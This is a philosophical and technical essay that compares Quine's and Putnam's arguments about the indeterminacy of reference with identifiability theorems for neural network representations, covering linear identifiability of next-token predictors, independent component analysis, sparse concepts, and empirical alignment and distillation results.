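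Putnam also wanted the two interpretations to disagree somewhere. He chose a world where some predicate is true of some things but not all, and a permutation there that changes the predicate's extension. This works for "cat", since one can swap a cat for something that isn't a cat, but it does not always work for relations. Barr's *Note on a Theorem of Putnam's* describes a counterexample found by the logician Edward Keenan. The world contains two things, and the language has one predicate, which relates each thing only to itself. Swapping the two things leaves that relation unchanged, and no other relation on two things makes the same sentences true. Barr proved by a different construction that the theorem holds for infinite domains. The counterexample does little harm to Putnam's philosophical point, because any ordinary language has many predicates like "cat".

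So even the truth values of all sentences in all possible worlds do not determine what the words refer to. This rules out a natural picture of understanding, on which a person first learns when whole sentences are true and can then work out what the words stand for. Reynolds objected to some proxy functions on the grounds that a speaker might stop believing in the proxies and so stop assenting to the reinterpreted sentence. This objection does not apply to Putnam's example. A speaker who came to think there are no cherries would take the actual world to fall under the middle row of the table, where cats* are cats, and would still assent to both sentences.

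Whether something is a cat* depends on what is happening elsewhere, on mats and in cherry trees, so one might object that "cat*" does not express a proper property. Putnam considered this objection in the book and replied that it depends on which words one starts with. A speaker who learned the starred words first and took them as basic could define "cat" by cases in terms of them, and to her "cat" would seem to be the word whose application depends on remote events. So definability alone doesn't favor cats over cats*. Putnam and Lewis mainly disagree about whether something else does.

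Unlike Quine, Putnam did not accept that reference is inscrutable. PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* describes his view as a reductio of metaphysical realism, meaning that it derives an absurd conclusion from that position in order to refute it. Putnam thought that "cow" plainly refers to cows. He blamed the absurd conclusion on the idea that a single relation, independent of all our theories, connects the word to the animals.

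### The premises

To identify the assumption behind the 1977 argument, Lewis began with an ordinary way of introducing words. A detective says that someone did certain things and calls him "Jack the Ripper". The name then refers to whoever did those things, or to whoever comes closest to having done them. The same method can introduce several words together, as when the detective thinks there were two murderers and describes Jack and Jill partly in terms of each other. Lewis called this local descriptivism. It works only if the words in the description already refer. What Lewis called global descriptivism applies the method to the entire vocabulary at once. There are then no older words to rely on, and the correct interpretation is whichever one makes the speaker's total theory true.

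With this view as a premise, the argument runs as follows.

1. The correct interpretation of a language is any interpretation that makes the speakers' total theory true (global descriptivism).
2. If the theory is consistent and the world has enough things in it, many interpretations make the theory true.
3. If someone proposes a further constraint on reference, it can take effect only as an addition to the theory, and then the second premise applies to the enlarged theory.
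4. So the theory cannot be false, except about how many things there are, and its words have no determinate reference.

Logic guarantees the second premise, so the dispute is about the others, and the third defends the first against objections. Putnam allowed two kinds of constraint. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) describes an operational constraint as a stipulation that a certain sentence is to be true if and only if a certain test has a certain result. A theoretical constraint applies to the theory as a whole, for example that it should be simple, or that different effects should always have different causes. Both kinds restrict which sentences are true, so two interpretations that make the same sentences true satisfy them equally well. The philosopher Jody Azzouni agrees that theoretical constraints do little by themselves to fix reference. A causal constraint looks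 more promising, because causes are not sentences, but Putnam replied that how the word "causes" can refer to one relation is as much of a puzzle as how the word "cat" can refer to cats.

Lewis was puzzled that Putnam spoke only about ideal theories, when the conclusion seems to follow for any consistent theory. The best explanation he could find was that the first premise is about a future theory. A detective might intend "Jack the Ripper" to refer to whoever fits the theory that the investigation would eventually reach if it went on improving forever, and a whole community might intend its words in the same way. Our present theory could then be false, because it might differ from the ideal one, but the ideal theory could not be false. Lewis also doubted that the conclusion conflicts with traditional realism. Traditional anti-realists deny that there is a world apart from our thoughts, or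 that our words ever refer to it. Putnam's argument allows that the world and its parts exist, but implies that our words have too many correct interpretations rather than none.

### Conforming to a constraint

Lewis rejected the third premise. He argued that if a constraint on reference exists, an interpretation has to conform to it, not merely make a statement of the constraint true.

Suppose that a name refers to the thing people were looking at when they introduced it, and that they were looking at the rabbit a when they introduced "Ada". Someone adds to the theory the sentence "People were looking at Ada when they introduced 'Ada'". Apply Quine's map from the last section, which sends a to b, and let it leave people and their words unchanged. "Ada" now refers to b, and "looking at" relates people to the proxies of what they were looking at, so it relates them to b. The added sentence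 is still true, so it does not exclude this interpretation. But the constraint requires "Ada" to refer to what people were actually looking at, which was a. An interpretation that assigns b to "Ada" violates the constraint, however many sentences about looking it makes true.

This seems right as far as it goes. Putnam's defender can ask how the words in the constraint, such as "looking at", come to refer to one relation and not another. The advocate of the constraint can answer that they refer in the way the constraint describes, and the defender can ask the same question about that answer. Lewis granted that under the rules of debate the defender never loses, but remarked that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". An account of reference may be correct, and its own words may refer in the way it describes, even if nobody can establish this to a critic who questions every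 word. The philosopher Michael Devitt had made the same point for causal theories, saying that "causally related" refers to causal relations because it stands in a causal relation to them.

Iseda offers two replies on Putnam's behalf. If we can investigate the causal relation, then our descriptions of it are open to reinterpretation like everything else, and if we can't, the relation is no use to a realist in stating her view. The first reply repeats the third premise. The second is not obviously true, since a speaker may refer to things through a relation she can't describe, as children do. Iseda's observation that each side begs the question is more convincing. Putnam assumes that only operational and theoretical constraints fix reference, and Devitt assumes that causal relations do.

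Lewis thought there was a better reason for holding that any constraint is just more theory. People might suppose that we make a theory of reference true, since language is a human convention and we can refer however we like. He found this view in Putnam's remark that "We interpret our languages or nothing does". If it were right, we would have to establish a constraint by saying or thinking something, and whatever we said or thought would join the theory and be open to reinterpretation with the rest of it. Lewis concluded that reference is not wholly up to us, and that our words and thoughts don't settle what we refer to, or even how that is settled.

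His reply therefore needs a constraint that holds whether or not anybody has adopted it. He was sure that there is one, because he considered Putnam's conclusion plainly false, and he was inclined to think, without claiming to have proved it, that the constraint lies in the things referred to. Some properties mark real similarities between things, and interpretations that assign those properties are better candidates. If a set like {c} with its two gerrymandered pairs is a poor candidate, a theory can once again be false. Philosophers still disagree about whether Lewis accepted this constraint in combination with global descriptivism. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, cite his letters as evidence that he did. Wolfgang Schwarz, who had denied it in 2014, says in his reply, *Lewis on magnetism*, that he is not convinced.

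### Reference and greference

Even if a constraint holds without our having chosen it, we can still ask why it should matter to us more than others. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta asks this in a draft of January 2026. Suppose that use plus naturalness fixes reference, as Lewis proposed. Dasgupta introduces another property of properties, graturalness, and another relation, greference, which is fixed by use plus graturalness. He argues that greference is as good as reference unless some correspondence between words and things is normatively privileged, meaning roughly that we ought to care about it, or ought to make our beliefs true according to it.

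We can easily construct such a relation from a proxy function. Let f again map a to b, b to c and c to a, and count a set as gratural to the degree that the set it came from is natural. The set of b and c is then as gratural as the set of rabbits, a and b, is natural. Any interpretation and its transported version make the same sentences true, and the transported version scores as well on graturalness as the original does on naturalness. So if the ordinary interpretation strikes the best balance between use and naturalness, the transported one strikes the best balance between use and graturalness. "Rabbit" then refers to a and b, and grefers to b and c. This assumes that use constrains interpretation only through the truth of sentences. If use includes causal connections, we also have to transport those, replacing causing with a relation that holds between proxies.

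With the proxy construction, a sentence is true under greference whenever it is true. This need not hold for other rankings of properties. For example, a ranking that favors the hen by herself, together with the pairs (c, a) and (c, b), could make the false theory about Ada, Bo and Cy true under greference. The same could happen with an ideal theory that passes every test but is false on Lewis's account. If such a theory is true under greference, revising it to make it true would not improve any of its predictions. A realist who thinks scientists are mistaken to hold it has to explain why they should want truth rather than truth under greference.

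Lewis could answer that naturalness marks real similarities and graturalness does not. He held that the aim of physics is to discover the most natural properties, and that a physicalist should take this at face value. But somebody could aim to discover the most gratural properties instead, and Lewis would then need to explain what is better about the first project. He could not do so by pointing out that the English word "reference" refers to reference, since it also grefers to greference. Devitt's defense of causal theories suggests a different kind of privilege. Iseda reports Devitt's example of a woman who strokes a cat called Nana and says "I love this cat". The ordinary interpretation helps to explain what she is doing, and an interpretation on which she hates some dog does not. Iseda replies that the odd interpretation might also explain it if she had different beliefs and desires.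 That may be so, but somebody would have to supply those beliefs and desires, and the explanation would also have to connect a dog with a hand that is stroking a cat.

A modest realist, who holds only that there is a fact about what "rabbit" refers to, can reply to Dasgupta's argument by agreeing that there is also a fact about what it grefers to and adding that the two facts don't conflict. The argument has force against a realist who holds that reference is worth having, or that a false theory is defective because it is false. That realist has to defend a claim about value, and neither the logic of interpretations nor a list of natural properties supplies one.

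### Van Fraassen's diagnosis

Van Fraassen thought that the paradox arises earlier, when Putnam applies a theorem about interpretations to the language in which he states it. Putnam told his audience to choose an interpretation and map its members onto the pieces of the world, and van Fraassen asked whether anyone could do this. Functions that assign coordinates to the points of a perfect mathematical sphere exist, but nobody can pick one by choosing a point as the north pole, because nothing distinguishes any point from the others. We can do this on the Earth because we can identify the pole without relying on the coordinates.

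He turned this into a dilemma. If we can't describe the things in the world, we can't identify any function from our words to those things. If we can describe them, we can also tell a right assignment from a wrong one. A speaker who has the word "cat" can reject any interpretation of her language that doesn't assign the set of cats to "cat". Someone may reply that the argument needs only the existence of a suitable function, whether or not anyone can pick it out. Van Fraassen answered that a theory can be false even if some interpretation makes it true. Every such interpretation might fail to assign the set of cats to "cat", or might make "The total number of dinosaurs was a multiple of 17" true when it wasn't. In that case the theory, stated in our own language, is false. Putnam had equated "true" with "true under some interpretation", and the two differ for sentences that we are using ourselves.

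Van Fraassen called "'Cat' denotes cats" a pragmatic tautology. Someone who counts "cat" as one of her own words cannot coherently deny it, though it is not a necessary truth, since "cat" might have denoted gnats if English had developed differently. If she worried that her word "green" had the wrong extension, she would have to say that "green" is not true of some green things, and she cannot say that while using "green" as her own word. Van Fraassen concluded that "How is reference fixed?" is a pseudo-problem when asked about one's own whole language. He also disputed how Lewis arrived at the question, arguing that if local descriptivism explains how each stage of a language grew out of the one before, there is no further question about where the language as a whole got its reference.

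Van Fraassen is right that truth is not the same as truth under some interpretation, and this is enough to stop the argument that an ideal theory cannot be false. His dismissal of the further question of why words denote what they do is less convincing. Local descriptivism relies on older words at every stage, so it cannot explain the first words. He took this to show only that we need a better, empirical account of how language grows. But since he agreed that "cat" might have denoted gnats, there should be some explanation of why it denotes cats. If the explanation is the history of the word, then that history helps fix what the word denotes, as Lewis wanted an external constraint to do, and the question has an answer.

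Van Fraassen said explicitly that his solution does not help anyone who studies a foreign language. In his example, Piet, a Dutch speaker learning English, asks in Dutch whether "cat" is a word for cats. This is an ordinary empirical question, and the answer could be no. When Jane, an English speaker, asks the same question in English, she can only answer yes. Van Fraassen thought that the philosophers' worry about their own words was a confused version of Piet's question about somebody else's. He was not surprised that anthropologists who had only recordings of an unknown language could not arrive at a unique translation. A researcher who asks what a direction in a trained system stands for is in Piet's position, since the direction is not a word of her own language.

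## What identifiability theorems fix and what they leave open

To find out what a direction in a trained model stands for, a researcher first needs to know how far the data determine the representation that contains it, which depends on the assumptions. If latent variables may produce the data in any way, the data determine almost nothing about them. For next-token predictors, the token probabilities determine the last representation up to an invertible linear map. Some theorems with stronger assumptions leave open little more than the order and scale of the coordinates.

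### A rotation that no data can reveal

Suppose a program makes pictures of a ball. For each picture, it samples two numbers independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The first, z₁, sets the ball's size, and the second, z₂, sets its brightness. A function g, the decoder, turns the two numbers into a picture. A learning system gets only the pictures, and we want it to recover the numbers.

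The probability density of a pair is

p(z₁, z₂) = exp(−(z₁² + z₂²) / 2) / 2π

The density of a standard Gaussian pair (z₁, z₂) depends only on the pair's squared distance from the origin, z₁² + z₂², which doesn't change under rotation about the origin. So if we rotate every pair by 45 degrees, sending (z₁, z₂) to ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2), the rotated pairs also have a standard Gaussian distribution.

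A second program draws a pair (w₁, w₂) from the same Gaussian, rotates it 45 degrees clockwise, and passes the result to g. It makes the same pictures as the original program, with the same probabilities, but the picture that the original makes from (1, 1) comes from (0, √2) in the second. Increasing w₁ makes the ball larger and dimmer, and increasing w₂ makes it larger and brighter. You could not tell from any number of pictures which program made them. Any other angle would also work, so there are infinitely many such programs.

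The trick also works for other distributions. If size or brightness is not Gaussian, we can replace each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the pair, and convert the results back by percentile. The new pair has the same distribution as the old one, but each new number depends on both old ones.

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen published an early result of this kind in 1999. Squires and Ravikumar's *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) cites it for the point that independent latent variables and a noiseless decoder are not enough for any meaningful guarantee. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that whenever there are two or more independent latent variables with densities, infinitely many models produce the same data. A representation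 that separates the latent variables of one of these models has to mix those of another. The mixing can be so thorough that a change in any one of the original variables changes all of the new ones, as Locatello explains in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021).

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that unlimited data would not help. It also acknowledges that the theorem covers arbitrary data and ignores any structure real data may have, so a particular learning method may happen to find the true variables. That success would depend partly on the method's built-in preferences, and someone would have to argue that those preferences suit the data.

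Noise causes a different problem. In a version of an example from Squires and Ravikumar, half of all texts show a feature u and the other half show v. On one explanation, three quarters of texts express concept a, and these show u two thirds of the time and v otherwise. The rest express concept b and always show v. On a rival explanation, half of texts express concept c and always show u, and the other half express concept d and always show v. Both explanations predict the same data. But a text that shows v has an even chance of expressing concept a on the first explanation and certainly expresses concept d on the second, so renaming the concepts does not turn one explanation into the other.

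### Differences against a reference token

The theorem for next-token predictors concerns two models of the form p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x) that assign the same probabilities. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved it in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* for a family that includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers. They compared the functions f and g rather than the parameters, because many different parameter settings give the same functions. For instance, exchanging two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the functions.

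The theorem assumes a diversity condition. In Marconato and colleagues' version, the context vectors f(x) must span the representation space, meaning that sums of their multiples can reach any point in it. The differences g(y) − g(y₀) must span it too, where y₀ is any token chosen as a reference. A model with M dimensions therefore needs at least M + 1 tokens, and most language models have many more.

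To derive the result, divide the probability of a token y by the probability of the reference token. Z(x) cancels, and taking logarithms gives

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second model (f′, g′) assigns the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both models, and so

f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀))

Each token y gives one equation of this kind, so M tokens whose differences are linearly independent give M linear equations for the M unknown entries of f′(x).

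The toy models A and B, with their three tokens, show how this works. Let "of" be the reference token. In model A the differences are (2, 1) for "mat" and (2, 0) for "sofa", and in model B they are (2, −1) and (2, −2). Write (a, b) for a context vector in model A and (u, v) for the vector of the same context in model B. The equations are

2a + b = 2u − v (from "mat")
2a = 2u − 2v (from "sofa")

Subtracting one equation from the other gives v = b, and then u = a + b. So model B's vector is (a + b, b) in every context. For the context (2, 1), the vector is (3, 1), and both sides equal 5 in the "mat" equation and 4 in the "sofa" equation.

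The map that takes (a, b) to (a + b, b) is a matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying the token vectors by the inverse transpose of A keeps every token's score the same. The inverse of A has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), so its transpose has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). This matrix sends the vector for "sofa" from (1, 0) to (1, −1). The score of "sofa" was 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and it is now 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2.

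In general, two models that meet the condition assign the same probabilities if and only if there is an invertible matrix A such that

f′(x) = A f(x) and g′(y) − g′(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ (g(y) − g(y₀))

for every context x and every token y, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose. The equation for the tokens concerns differences because adding the same vector to every token vector leaves the probabilities unchanged. Every invertible matrix gives an equivalent model, so the residual transformations are exactly the invertible linear maps. The two networks don't need the same number of hidden layers or the same architecture.

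The result fails without diversity. If the toy vocabulary contained only "sofa" and "of", the only difference would be (2, 0), and the output would depend only on the first entry of the context vector. The second entry could then be any function of the context. Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to such cases, and to pairs of models with different numbers of dimensions. They showed that the parts of the representations that affect the output are still related by an invertible linear map.

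Even when the theorem holds, "the direction" for something can be ambiguous. Suppose a researcher uses the vector (1, 0) in model A both as a probe and for steering. As a probe, it reads off the entry a, which equals u − v in model B, so the matching probe there is (1, −1). For steering, the researcher adds (1, 0) to the context vector in model A, and the matching addition in model B is still (1, 0). One vector in model A therefore corresponds to two in model B, one for each use. Angles can also differ between the models. The context vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular in model A, but their counterparts in model B, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are 45 degrees apart.

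### All or none

Linear maps preserve some of the properties people study in these representations. Parallel steps between vectors stay parallel after the map, and a flat boundary that separates English texts from the others becomes another flat boundary that separates them. So when diversity holds, if one model has such a pattern, every model with the same probabilities has it too.

Marconato and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, this holds more generally. They treated a relation between things as a matrix, which let them cover several kinds of linear pattern at once. In "Jimi Hendrix plays the guitar", a matrix for "plays" takes the vector for Jimi Hendrix to the vector for the guitar. They showed that either all of the models that generate a given next-token distribution have the linear property in question, or none do. The conditions are important because, without diversity,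 two equivalent models can differ by a non-linear distortion in the part of the representation that does not affect the output. Vectors that form a parallelogram in one model may then not form one in the other.

This result explains why equivalent models share a linear property, but not why any of them has it, since it allows that none do. It also doesn't settle what the property's label refers to. In the example about English, the model's own answers sort the texts. Equivalent models agree on the sorting because the question and the answers are strings, and the models assign the same probabilities to strings. The theorem does not need to assume that the word "English" refers to anything.

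### Assumptions that leave only order and scale

Stronger assumptions about a latent-variable model can rule out some of the alternative coordinates that the ball example allows. Suppose size and brightness are independent and each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so that the pairs fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. In the diamond, when one coordinate is at its maximum, the other must be 0, but when one is near 0, the other can take almost any value in its range. The rotated coordinates are therefore not independent, so a learning system that looks for independent coordinates can reject them. This works only if the decoder is linear, since otherwise the percentile trick could restore independence.

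Turning the square by 90 degrees, however, maps it onto itself, exchanging the two coordinates and flipping the sign of one. Squires and Ravikumar credit Pierre Comon with a 1994 theorem for the general case, which requires a linear, one-to-one decoder and independent latent variables with variance 1, at most one of them Gaussian. The theorem leaves open signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. Their restatement leaves open only the order, but flipping a sign also preserves independence and variance.

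Squires and Ravikumar give a general method for proving such results. They consider the transformations that keep the distribution of the latent variables within its assumed class, and those that keep the decoder within its assumed class. The theorem has to leave open any transformation in both sets. With independent Gaussian variables and a linear decoder, the transformations in both sets are rotations and reflections. Ruling out the Gaussian shrinks the first set, and hence the overlap.

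Sparsity is another such assumption, and like Lewis's naturalness it favors some descriptions over others. Suppose there are three concepts, each text expresses only one of them, and the representation of a text is the strength of its concept times a fixed vector for that concept. Let the vectors be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The representations then lie on three lines through the origin, and with enough texts anyone can find the lines. But the data do not determine which line belongs to which concept. They do not determine the scale either, since the point (2, 2) could be strength 2 along (1, 1) or strength 1 along (2, 2).

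The general theorem allows up to s concepts at a time and requires any 2s of the vectors to be linearly independent. This prevents two different combinations of s concepts from producing the same representation, because their difference would be a combination of at most 2s vectors that adds up to zero. Given this requirement and a few technical assumptions, the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale. Sparse autoencoders, which are widely used to find interpretable directions in language models, make a similar assumption but usually do not enforce the condition on the vectors. Squires and Ravikumar cite reports that training the same sparse autoencoder from different random seeds can produce very different concepts.

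Other theorems use differences between groups of data, or interventions on the latent variables. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, consider pictures sorted into classes such as "shark" and "turtle". In their example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "shell" and "ocean". Comparing the two classes separates "shell" from the concepts of sharks, and it separates "predator" and "sleek body" as a pair from "ocean" and "shell". If the classes are diverse enough, the theorem identifies every concept that depends on them, up to a permutation and a separate transformation of each concept. Such a transformation can be more drastic than a change of scale, and might, for example, replace a temperature by its cube.

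Authors in this field usually treat the permutation as harmless. Zheng and colleagues call it a "standard permutation indeterminacy" and describe what remains open once their conditions hold as "trivial indeterminacy". Squires and Ravikumar list relabellings of the concepts among the "simple symmetries". Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) give a reason in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. They say signed permutations are "generally not resolvable" because there is no reasonable way to specify an order for the latent variables or a sign for each. For example, they ask whether an object's horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left.

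The relabelling relation has a precise definition in Squires and Ravikumar's framework. A model there is a pair (Q, K), where Q is a probability distribution over vectors of concepts and K is the rule that turns a vector of concepts c into features, possibly with some noise. Two models (Q, K) and (Q′, K′) are equivalent up to relabelling if there is a permutation matrix S, which only reorders the entries of a vector, such that

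- if c has the distribution Q, then Sc has the distribution Q′
- K(c) = K′(Sc) for every c, except perhaps some with total probability zero

The two models therefore produce the same features with the same probabilities. A text that has c = (3, 0) in one model has c = (0, 3) in the other, where the two concepts are exchanged, and K′ turns (0, 3) into the features that K made from (3, 0). Both the distribution of c and the rule K have to change, because exchanging the entries of c without changing K would generally change the features.

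Despite its name, this operation only reorders the coordinates and doesn't change any words. An interpreter who has written "French" beside coordinate 1 of the original model should write it beside coordinate 2 of the relabelled one.

No assumption that treats all coordinates alike can fix their order. If a list of variables is independent, or sparse, or free of Gaussians, then so is the same list in another order. To fix the order, we have to single out a coordinate by what it tracks, which already attaches the label. Zheng and colleagues' classes help in part, because the theorem can also recover which concepts go with which classes. An interpreter can then look for the coordinate used only for turtles, but only because somebody had already sorted the pictures into turtles and sharks.

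### Separately trained models

Roeder and colleagues tested their theorem by training two small models with two-dimensional representations on the same text. They found a linear map that brought one model's points close to the other's. Nelson and colleagues have since measured this agreement in larger models. They call agreement between separately trained models statistical identifiability, and recovery of the true latent variables structural identifiability. They count representations as nearly identifiable if a permitted transformation brings them within a distance ε of each other.

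In their main comparison, they used pairs of models with the same architecture and training objective, trained independently on the same data. One pair were Pythia-160M language models, and another were ResNet-18 image classifiers. For each input, they computed the vector just before the output layer in both models, then looked for the map that best carried one model's vectors to the other's. The error is the average remaining distance divided by the largest distance between any two vectors.

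| Map from one model to the other | Pythia-160M | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed permutation of the coordinates | 0.219 | 0.382 |
| The same, after independent component analysis | 0.202 | 0.312 |
| Rotation or reflection, with rescaling | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| Any linear map | 0.131 | 0.175 |

Independent component analysis looks for axes along which a model's coordinates are as independent as possible, as in Comon's theorem. Nelson and colleagues ran it on each model separately and then matched up the axes. This closed 25% of the gap between permutations and rotations for the language models and 40% for the image classifiers. Pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches of images, aligned more closely, with errors of 0.036 and 0.048 under a linear map. In one pair, independent component analysis closed 59% of the gap.

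Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the language models excellent, which seems generous. A linear map has far more adjustable numbers than a permutation, and they measured the error on the same data they used to fit the maps, so linear maps were bound to do better. An error of 13% of the largest distance is a bigger share of a typical distance, and the comparison has no baseline from unrelated models. In the first row, matching coordinates one to one leaves an error of 0.219, so an interpreter can't expect a label for one coordinate of a Pythia model to fit some single coordinate of its twin.

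Nelson and colleagues also proved a result about earlier layers, which the theorem for next-token predictors does not cover. If the training objective fixes the network's output, an earlier representation is nearly identifiable up to rotations, reflections and shifts, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). Here 1 + L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network stretches or shrinks small distances. If the rest of the network preserves distances exactly, L and the error are both 0, but if it can stretch them by 10%, the square root is already 0.46. When Nelson and colleagues reduced L in pairs of small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, the error shrank, consistent with the theorem. They acknowledge that L is difficult to measure in practice.

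To test structural identifiability, they scored ordinary autoencoders on modularity, the degree to which each learned coordinate encodes only one true factor. Computing this score requires knowing the true factors, so they used pictures from four data sets, mostly synthetic, whose makers had varied factors such as colour and position. The average score was 0.39, and applying independent component analysis raised it to 0.65.

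### Nearly equal distributions

Two separately trained models never assign exactly the same probabilities, so the exact theorem does not apply to real pairs such as the two Pythias. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) found that when the probabilities are only close, what follows depends on how closeness is measured.

Researchers usually measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given context, this is the average over tokens of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Each token is weighted by its probability in one of the models, so improbable tokens barely affect the result. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a million, another gives it one in a trillion, and they agree almost exactly on the rest. The KL divergence is then about 0.00001, but the token's scores,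 relative to those of the other tokens, differ by about 14 between the models. Nielsen and some of the same colleagues had shown in 2025 that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have representations that no linear map brings close together.

The 2026 paper uses the logit distance instead, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the two models' scores. A small logit distance does guarantee that the representations are approximately linear images of each other. A small KL divergence guarantees this only if no probability falls below some positive number τ, and then only through the bound

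(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the least probable token has a probability of at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is more than 23 million even in the best case. Nielsen and colleagues agree that the bound is of little use in practice.

They then tested the difference by distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network. One experiment used pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes such as a certain crest colour. The teacher learned to predict both from a ten-dimensional representation. The students learned only from the teacher's class outputs, some by minimizing the KL divergence and others by minimizing differences in scores. Nielsen and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to predict the attributes from each network's representation.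 They averaged the results over five teachers with five students each.

| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy on attributes | Linear similarity to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute score differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared score differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The similarity score is 1 when one representation is a linear function of the other. Guessing would get about 3% of the attributes right. The student trained on KL divergence named the birds as well as its teacher, but it had lost nearly all of the linearly readable information about their attributes. A researcher who found a direction for crest colour in the teacher would be wrong to infer from the student's equal accuracy that it had one too. This result does not contradict the all-or-none theorem, because the student's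 probabilities did not exactly match the teacher's.

Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run these experiments on language models. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the result was weaker but in the same direction, with similarity of about 0.52 for the KL students and 0.76 to 0.77 for the others. They also warn that matching the scores of improbable outputs could teach a student noise.

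Their result makes it harder to explain why separately trained models often align to some degree. Language models learn by minimizing cross-entropy, which amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from the data distribution, and a small KL divergence guarantees very little about representations. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that other factors may be responsible for the alignment, such as what happens early in training. If they are right, Roeder and colleagues' theorem does not by itself explain why the two Pythia models align as well as they do.

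## Where the parallel holds and where it breaks

Quine and Putnam reassign what the words of a language refer to, and the theorems about next-token predictors describe changes to the vectors from which a model computes its probabilities. In both cases a second change cancels the first, so the truth values of the sentences and the model's probabilities stay the same.

| Quine and Putnam | Identifiability theorems |
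|---|---|
| The total theory: every sentence the speaker holds true | The data distribution: the probability of each token after each text |
| An interpretation, which assigns things to words | A representation, which assigns vectors to texts |
| A proxy function, applied to every object | A residual transformation, applied to every context vector |
| Reassigned predicates, which make up for the moved names | Changed token vectors, which make up for the moved context vectors |
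| Every sentence keeps its truth value | Every token keeps its probability |

Contexts play the part of names here, and tokens play the part of predicates. A name and a predicate together give a truth value, much as a context and a token give a score. With P for a permutation and A for an invertible matrix, the two cancellations are

x is in F ⟺ P(x) is in P(F)
f(x) · g(y) = (A f(x)) · (A⁻ᵀ g(y))

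Both fail if someone makes only half of the change, as when the names changed reference but "chases" kept its old extension. If model A's context vector changes from (2, 1) to (3, 1) and its token vectors stay the same, the score of "mat" rises from 3 to 4 and the score of "of" falls from −2 to −3. "Of" then becomes about seven times less likely.

The top row of the table fits least well. A theory contains only sentences that somebody holds true, while a corpus also contains lies, questions and novels, and a predictor gives probabilities to all of them. Quine's stimulus meaning is a closer match, because a speaker's dispositions to assent or dissent, like a model's predictions, are responses to given circumstances. Reynolds's example about Everest showed that a proxy function can preserve truth values and still change those dispositions. This can't happen in the theorem, because it only compares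 models that respond identically to every context.

### What moves and what stays

A permutation keeps the words the same and changes what they refer to, whereas a residual transformation keeps the strings and their probabilities the same and changes the vectors. The theorem about residual transformations doesn't involve reference. Marconato and colleagues point out that their linear properties could hold of meaningless strings, so that the step from "1fv0sywi" to "eq2op3te" might be parallel to the step from "tqsqil2h" to "khdo5zof". They also proved that two steps between token vectors are parallel, in the part of the space that affects the output, if and only if the log of the probability ratio for one pair of tokens is the same multiple of the log ratio for the other pair in every context. So the parallel between "easy" to "easiest" and "lucky" to "luckiest" is a regularity in which strings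 follow which, and the proof doesn't use the explanation that English speakers can give for it.

The theorems also differ in what they compare. Roeder and colleagues wanted retraining to give roughly the same representations, so their theorem compares one model with another. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, compare a model with something outside it, the discrete latent concepts that they assume generate the tokens. They prove that under certain conditions a predictor's representations are approximately the logarithms of these concepts' probabilities given the context, up to a linear transformation.

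Suppose one such concept has the values 0 and 1, and a certain context makes 1 ninety percent likely. The logarithms are then about −2.30 for 0 and −0.11 for 1, and the theorem ties the model's vectors to these numbers. Someone who calls 1 "deceptive" and 0 "honest" has added those labels, and the proof would hold equally well if they were swapped. Liu and colleagues take their result as evidence that language models capture the factors that generate text. That depends on text having been generated by variables of the kind they assume. Even then, the result connects a vector to a variable in a statistical model, and doesn't establish whether that variable stands for anything people do when they deceive each other.

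### How much freedom each leaves

Putnam could use any permutation because any set can be the extension of a predicate, so the predicates can always be reassigned to compensate. But a next-token predictor computes every score as the dot product of a context vector and a token vector, so a change in the token vectors can cancel only an invertible linear map of the context vectors.

If we fix where a permutation sends two of ten objects, it can still arrange the other eight in 40,320 ways. In a two-dimensional model, fixing where a linear map sends the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) determines where it sends every other vector. If they go to (1, 0) and (1, 1), then (2, 1) has to go to twice (1, 0) plus (1, 1), which is (3, 1). Stronger assumptions, like those of independent component analysis, leave only eight maps in two dimensions, since the coordinates can be in two orders, each with four choices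 of sign.

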